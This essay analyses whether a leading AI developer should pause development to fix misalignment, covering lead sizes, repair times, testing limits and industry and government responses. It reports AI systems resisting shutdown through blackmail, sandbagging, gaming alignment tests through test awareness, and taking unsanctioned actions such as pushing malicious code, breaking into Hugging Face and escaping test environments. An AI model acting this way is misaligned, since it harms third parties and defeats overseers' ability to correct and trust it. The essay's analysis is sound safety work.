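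The financial damage would come later, when customers moved to better models from companies that hadn't stopped. Wang argues in Freedom Frequency that high revenue and plentiful compute help American laboratories attract the world's best researchers, including many from China. A long pause would weaken both attractions. It could also frighten investors. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and they may spend less if they can't use the clusters to build better models. In that case the pause would reduce the compute advantage that was supposed to let the leader pause without falling behind.

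Stopping for too long is itself dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks that pacing without an international agreement can gain at most about a year. It points out that America could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent, but officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were. Each month they took to notice a problem would shorten the lead by another r months. If America fell a month behind and still worked 1.9 times as fast, it would need about two months to catch up, and probably longer, since China would by then have the better AI researchers.

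Restarting has its own risk. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if an international agreement broke down after years of growth in compute, developers might race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they had when the agreement began. A pause of a few months would leave a much smaller surplus. Still, the extra chips that help a leader recover its position also make its models improve faster, which gives its safety team less time to spot the next fault.

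### Rivals at home

A company that pauses alone gets little help from America's ninefold compute advantage over China, because its closest rivals are American. These rivals have similar amounts of compute and don't need to copy its models to keep making progress, so r is close to 1 and a three-month pause would use up its whole lead. Its customers and researchers could also move to a competitor without leaving the country.

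Parrack's conclusion that the leader could pace development without giving up too much therefore applies to the United States only if all its leading companies slow down together. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. His company has committed to admitting outside evaluators, but he says that limiting the rate of progress requires coordination across the industry, some useful forms of which are legally difficult without government support. The AI Futures Project warns that any frontier company could break a voluntary agreement and send everyone back to racing.

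## How long it would take to fix misalignment

The total harm from a pause depends on how many months it takes to fix the misalignment, even if each month does little harm. Most scenarios assume a figure without arguing for it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs three months, while Kokotajlo now thinks a real fix would probably take more than a year. Other researchers' views range from no extra time to several decades.

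### What Greenblatt would do with the time

Greenblatt asks how developers should use the time they are likely to get, which depends on political will. Several of his plans end in a handoff, in which humans let AIs take over safety research. *AI 2040* labels its plans with similar letters but defines them differently.

| Plan | Who makes it possible | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
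| A | Governments cooperating closely | 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, from its own lead | Misalignment research, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team in a company whose leaders give it little support | No agreed lead | Getting safety research out of the models with limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
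| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Time explains only part of the difference, because a world that could agree on Plan A would also have more careful leaders and spend more on safety. He expects some risk to remain even after ten years of work.

The rule in the first section treats a repair as either finished or unfinished. If safety work instead lowers the risk gradually, a pause can be worthwhile even when the lead is too short to finish. Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of losing control if it continues, and four months of work would halve that. Suppose also that being overtaken has a cost of 0.5, on the scale where losing control costs 1. If the pause brings a 30% chance of being overtaken, its expected cost is

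0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29,

well below the 0.40 for continuing. On these invented numbers, the leader should pause unless the chance of being overtaken is above two thirds.

Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leaders matter most. Under Plan D, a safety team does useful work without a pause. A company with no lead therefore still has choices to make about safety, which the usual argument tends to leave out.

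### Decades, or no extra time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, proposes a halt that could last decades.

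They give several reasons for expecting fixing misalignment to be slow. Training automatically sets the billions or trillions of numbers in a model, and nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a particular goal. Developers have also failed to solve what should be easier problems, such as jailbreaks and models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in how training scores them. The hardest problems may appear only when a model is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake.

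On this view, no realistic lead is long enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. They accept that the United States would give up its lead.

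Optimists expect developers to fix misalignment during ordinary development. Researchers correct each model's faults in the next one, and well-behaved models help monitor and train their successors. If that works, premise 1 is wrong in the sense that matters, because developers never have to interrupt other research to make the repair.

Some people accept the optimists' evidence without sharing their confidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human, though he calls it a close decision. He is still very worried about future models. If alignment gets harder as models become more capable, good behaviour today would be weak evidence about how long a later repair would take.

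This disagreement limits what anyone can conclude from the size of a lead. Extending a lead from 6 to 12 months changes whether the leader can fix misalignment in time only if the fix takes between 6 and 12 months. If either the optimists or MIRI are right, the extension makes no difference to whether the leader finishes.

### Sixty months of research in three

AI labour is the main reason to think a short pause could be enough. With a trusted model and a research multiplier of 20, three months would nominally contain 60 months of research, and one year would contain two decades. MIRI's plan largely gives up this speedup, because its agreement would stop development before AIs could automate AI research. That may be part of the reason the plan allows for decades.

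The nominal figure assumes that every part of the work speeds up. If a share h of the research has to go at human speed, for example because people must read the results and decide what to trust, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/20).

| Share of the work at human speed | Overall speed-up | Research done in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 months |
| 5% | 10.3 | 31 months |
| 10% | 6.9 | 21 months |
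| 25% | 3.5 | 10 months |
| 50% | 1.9 | 6 months |

Checking only a tenth of the work at human speed removes almost two thirds of the benefit. A better model hardly helps after that, because even an infinitely fast AI would produce only 30 months of research in three months if that tenth were still done at human speed.

Experiments cause a similar delay. A multiplier of 20 already allows for the experiments that capability research needs, but a safety fix may need longer ones. A company may have to train a full-sized model to find out whether the fix survives training at that scale. If that takes three months, as Epoch AI suggested for a company copying a known method, one test uses up the whole pause.

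There is good evidence that AIs can do some of this research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip, then used the test scores to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

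All ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could see whether a method was working. A company pausing because it suspects its model of hiding something has no such test. Chen and colleagues consider that kind of problem more dangerous to automate, because the humans judging an AI's work could miss its mistakes. Anthropic adds that the study didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

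The calculation may not hold at all if the AI doing the research is itself suspected of being misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms slightly across a great deal of work. This could reduce 60 nominal months of safety research to far fewer effective months without any single result looking wrong. A company can avoid some of the danger by using an older model it trusts more, but that model will usually have a lower multiplier.

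Real multipliers are also much lower than 20. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged, with some doubt, that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. If that pace refers to overall progress, a doubling corresponds to a research multiplier of 3 under *AI 2027*'s method, which attributes half of normal progress to compute. A three-month pause that summer would then have produced less than nine months' worth of research, even before allowing for checking.

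### How fast real repairs have been

In 2025, Anthropic tested its models in fictional dilemmas and found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training: nearly all of it consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

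The researchers then tried different fixes on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three tests designed to elicit those behaviors.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with replies that reason about ethics | About 3% |
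| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last method used only about 1/28 as much text as the one above it, and none of that text resembled the tests. The method also improved behaviour more on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, training on situations like those in the tests lowered the scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had used that approach for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

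Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. Judging by those dates, the narrow fix took roughly four months and the broader one roughly six, both without a pause in capability work. That supports the optimists, at least for a fault that researchers can reproduce at will. A company that stopped all other work might have fixed it sooner.

But the broader fix had limits too. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit loopholes when its training rewards that. They also say that Anthropic's audits can't rule out that Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic in some situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change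 its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The incidents of summer 2026 fit Lindsey's description. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, and the model lacked its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software developer.

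Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had not removed them.

Diagnosis was also slow. Anthropic published its detailed assessment on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI published its account on 4 August. Part of that time was probably spent on review and coordination with AISI, and Anthropic had already changed some of its practices by the end of August. But OpenBrain's whole lead in *AI 2027* is about nine weeks, and it has to both investigate and repair its model in that time.

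OpenBrain's researchers repair Safer-1 by reading its reasoning in English, a step that may also be getting harder to copy. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wanted a more readable model might have to spend the first part of its pause training one.

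### How a developer would know when to restart

A pause for repairs is supposed to end when the model is fixed, but it is hard to find a test that a fixed model passes and an unfixed one fails. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had learned to recognise when it was being tested, so the score was less reassuring than it looked.

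The same doubt applies to the models that came after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. If the reason is better training, the fix has made progress, but if the newer models were just more aware that they were being tested, it may not have started. A company would end its pause in the first case and keep working on the fix in the second, but the test scores would be the same in both.

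A short calculation shows why more time doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its fix worked. A fixed model always passes the test, and an unfixed one passes with probability b. After a pass, the chance that the fix worked is

1 / (1 + b).

If b, the chance that an unfixed model passes the test, is 0.1, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 91%. If b is 0.8, a pass raises it only to 56%. Ten passes would raise it to 90%, but only if each test gave an unfixed model a fresh chance of failing. A model that passes because it recognises tests will probably recognise all ten, in which case the later passes add almost no evidence. An extra six months of lead would allow time for many more tests of this kind but leave the developer about as unsure as before.

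Developers can estimate b by deliberately training a fault into a model and checking whether their tests catch it. Anthropic cites its experience with such models as part of its case that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Another limitation, which Anthropic lists in making its case, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

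In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause it and less because of alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

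A model that is safe because it is weak gives a company deciding whether to restart no evidence that a repair worked. The company also can't rely on that weakness for safety once it makes a more capable model.

Researchers can't safely test a model in the most important situations, those in which it could succeed if it turned against its developers. Carlsmith (2025) calls these "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Researchers can study a model only where such an attempt would fail, then hope that it behaves the same way where one would succeed. More research on how training generalises would make that hope more reasonable, as would better methods of inspecting a model's internal activity. Lindsey considers these methods more urgent as written reasoning becomes less useful. A pause could give researchers time for both kinds of research, but nobody knows how long either would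 take.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready to certify anything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Most of the safety claims companies make are too vague for an outsider to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of their evidence first, so that the industry can develop common standards from it.

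Without such a standard, a pause has no natural end. The public statement against superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 does make resuming conditional on broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and on strong public support. A group of governments might be able to wait for that, but a company with a rival two months behind can't. Its pause would probably end when the rival got close, whether or not the misalignment had been fixed. A longer lead would allow more time for the work, but the company might still not know whether it had succeeded.

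## What companies and governments did about slowing down in 2026

If a pause is likely to end when a rival gets close, it matters what companies have promised to do then and what they actually do. Rivals got close several times in 2026, and the responses of companies and governments are evidence about three premises of the rule for pausing: that rivals don't stop, that a month of pausing shortens the lead by about a month, and that being overtaken is at least as bad as continuing.

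### What the companies' own rules allow

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company must have before it builds more dangerous models. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. A revision in October 2024 allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

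In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It committed instead to delaying development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This policy is close to the rule in the first section.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

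OpenAI's clause depends on a competitor's release, which outsiders can observe, while Anthropic's commitment depends on its own opinion of who is ahead, which is hard to check. The best American companies were at most two or three months apart in 2026, and the error in their test scores could be larger than that gap. A company this close to its rivals can honestly say it has no clear lead and so no duty to delay.

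### Asking for a way to slow down

In its June report on AI building AI, Anthropic put premise 2 in terms of arms control. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the report's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continues "could inherit the lead". Earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, according to the report.

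Goldstein thinks Anthropic understated the difficulty of a global pause. Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of how to manage self-improving AI, and he sees no prospect of a global pause without China.

In late July, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the American government for help pacing AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

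*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

The statement is good evidence that people near the top of these companies feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they actually are, because some signatories help set the pace that the others feel they must match.

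### Amodei's call in September

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In his essay he says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about misalignment from the weak models of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

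Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development considerably, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

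Amodei worries that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
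3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Evaluators could tell a company's competitors whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow the company down by themselves.

Competitors responded quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right." Neither said his company would slow down first.

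ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety. Putting it into practice is harder* (2026) points out that, in theory, the leading companies could slow down at any time. It lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Competition law may be another, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said, however, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. He is right about anything a company does alone, so the law can't explain why each company waited for the others.

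Critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is ahead, so the September proposal is consistent with both real concern and self-interest.

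### If China does not slow down

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was that China and other adversaries might not slow down, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In his essay, Amodei answers that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

Bauschard quotes Amodei's reasons for that limit, which are that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if those projects avoid disaster, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. In the first section's notation, Amodei is claiming that q, the rival's chance of losing control, is higher than the leader's p, and that g, the harm from a rival that keeps control, is large.

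The first claim is hard to reconcile with the summer's events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal and pulled US Census data with access keys they had found online. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei himself warns against treating the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

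Chinese developers may have had worse incidents. People know about the American incidents because companies, evaluators and journalists published them, and Chinese companies might not do the same. The American record is a reason to raise estimates of p but is little evidence about q, so it weakens the argument that the United States must stay ahead because its companies are more careful. It doesn't affect the argument about military domination, which depends on g.

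Amodei's practical answer is to slow China and bargain with it at the same time. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. For negotiations he describes several possible agreements, from the most feasible to the least:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
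- tests for risks such as cyberattacks before anyone releases a model, perhaps through a global standards body;
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei argues that a speed limit would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The growth formulas in an earlier section partly support him. If both countries slow down, a lead of a given number of months amounts to less progress and is less likely to become decisive. But this also means that a government hoping for a decisive lead would have more to lose from such a treaty than he suggests.

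### How Washington and Beijing responded

American officials mostly replied that competing with China mattered more than slowing down. Qi, citing Reuters, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they build, but said it was important to stay ahead of China.

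On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies honour the accord, outsiders may learn more about how they work, but the companies can keep working as fast as before.

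The government could do more if it chose. As Goldstein describes, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Although the order limited who could use the models and not how quickly Anthropic could build the next ones, it suggests that the government held back from slowing companies down in September mainly because it didn't want to.

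China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carried the same criticism.

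Other Chinese commentators saw no real difference between Amodei and the officials who opposed him. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies were nervous about Chinese progress and wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". He predicted that no company would slow down. State newspapers chose these commentators, so their agreement is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think.

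Liu Shengyu, a researcher who writes low-level chip code at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expects AI to match his work within six months or a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu explains why he keeps working. He argues that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would still develop models that would end his career. He also writes that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

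Liu's reasoning combines premise 2 with a version of premise 5 in which the Americans are the dangerous winners. In the precipice model, where a trailing team takes risks to overtake the leader, this would count as high enmity on the trailing team's part. Liu's reasoning also makes it harder to win support for Amodei's combination of chip controls and talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

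According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State…*, Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't verify a pause because each side decides what to report.

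### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, went further than the first. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general.

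Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version without waiting for a law.

A waiting period costs much less than a pause of the same length, because the company can continue its research with its previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does, waiting D days sets the company back by

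D(1 − 1/k)

days.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Companies therefore give up little by following the rule while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but they would give up much more if an intelligence explosion began. This is a sensible design, although it also means companies would be most tempted to break the rule during an intelligence explosion, when it would matter most.

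In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per generation hopelessly small. He supposes that humans lose control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress stops during each wait. The 14-day waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. But progress wouldn't stop during the waits, and if each new model doubled the speed of research, the longer waits would delay it by only six to nine months.

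Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. This position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander had argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin had replied in its defence. Häggström's principle contradicts the fifth premise, because it implies that a company should stop even if a worse rival then takes its place.

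Anthropic is making a larger sacrifice by delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has pushed back pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the whole project slipped by six weeks and an equally fast American rival kept going, Anthropic would lose 1.4 months, around half of the two- or three-month lead that an American company could hope for in 2026. The loss is probably smaller, because its staff can still run experiments and prepare a better training run.

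Anthropic slowed down by a useful fraction of its likely lead without an agreement, which is modest evidence against the second premise and Ma's prediction. A purely self-interested leader would have asked everyone to slow down without doing so itself. But Amodei also says that responsible practices spread best from the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to slow down only as much as it can while staying in the lead.

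Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. They had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of several months.

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei has the order of steps wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He recommends pausing research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He would restart only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

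Under this plan, the leader would use part of its lead to find out whether premise 2 is true. By the estimates in earlier sections, a three-month national pause would use up 1.6 to 3 months of an American lead of four to nine months. The United States could probably make the offer once and still be ahead if China refused. A single company could not do this, because its American competitors would overtake it while it waited for China's answer.

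### What OpenAI's stops cost it

OpenAI has slowed down or stopped more often than any other company covered here, mostly because it had to. Its record is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on premise 3, the claim that a company loses about a month of lead for each month it pauses.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused parts of its frontier-model development | Agents had broken into Hugging Face |
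| August | Said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra | Cybersecurity concerns |
| September | Paused training for a second time | Agents had escaped a secure test environment again |
| End of September | Cancelled the release of Astra | Safety concerns |

The stops were short. Parrack's estimate of weeks to months covers the pauses, the cancelled release and some failed training runs. All four stops fell between the start of July and the end of September, so even a complete halt would have lasted at most three months. The actual halts were partial, and OpenAI could continue other research during them. Although one release was cancelled, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November.

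OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while its safety work continued, according to ABC News. The decision postpones a large source of money but doesn't directly slow research.

Before the stops, OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic by the measurements in an earlier section, or slightly ahead counting only public models. In September, Karpf thought Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI, though he was writing mainly about business.

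In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra became the first model to score 100%. OpenAI had been level with Anthropic or slightly ahead, and was therefore now level or slightly behind.

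Premise 3 predicts a loss of that size if the stops delayed OpenAI by about a month, but one would expect the same loss if they caused no delay and Anthropic had a good autumn. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a month's delay would lower a company's relative score by about 1.2 points. The published scores can be wrong by several points, and different tests rank the two companies differently. Nobody could reliably detect a month's delay in those results, even if everything else had stayed the same.

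Other things changed too, so nobody knows how good OpenAI's models would have been in November without the stops. Companies also don't stop at random. One that trains powerful agents quickly and with weak supervision may have both more accidents and faster progress, which would partly hide how much stopping slowed it down. And a cancelled release lowers a company's public ranking, but its researchers can still use the model.

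OpenAI's case also differs from the decision in *AI 2027* in the most important ways. Its stops were partial and lasted weeks, its nearest rival was American, and it kept its chips. Unlike OpenBrain, it didn't have to replace its best model with a much weaker one. Its experience is good evidence that a leading company can interrupt its work for a few weeks and stay near the front, but little evidence of how far four months without capability research would set a company back, or how much ground a Chinese company would gain in that time.
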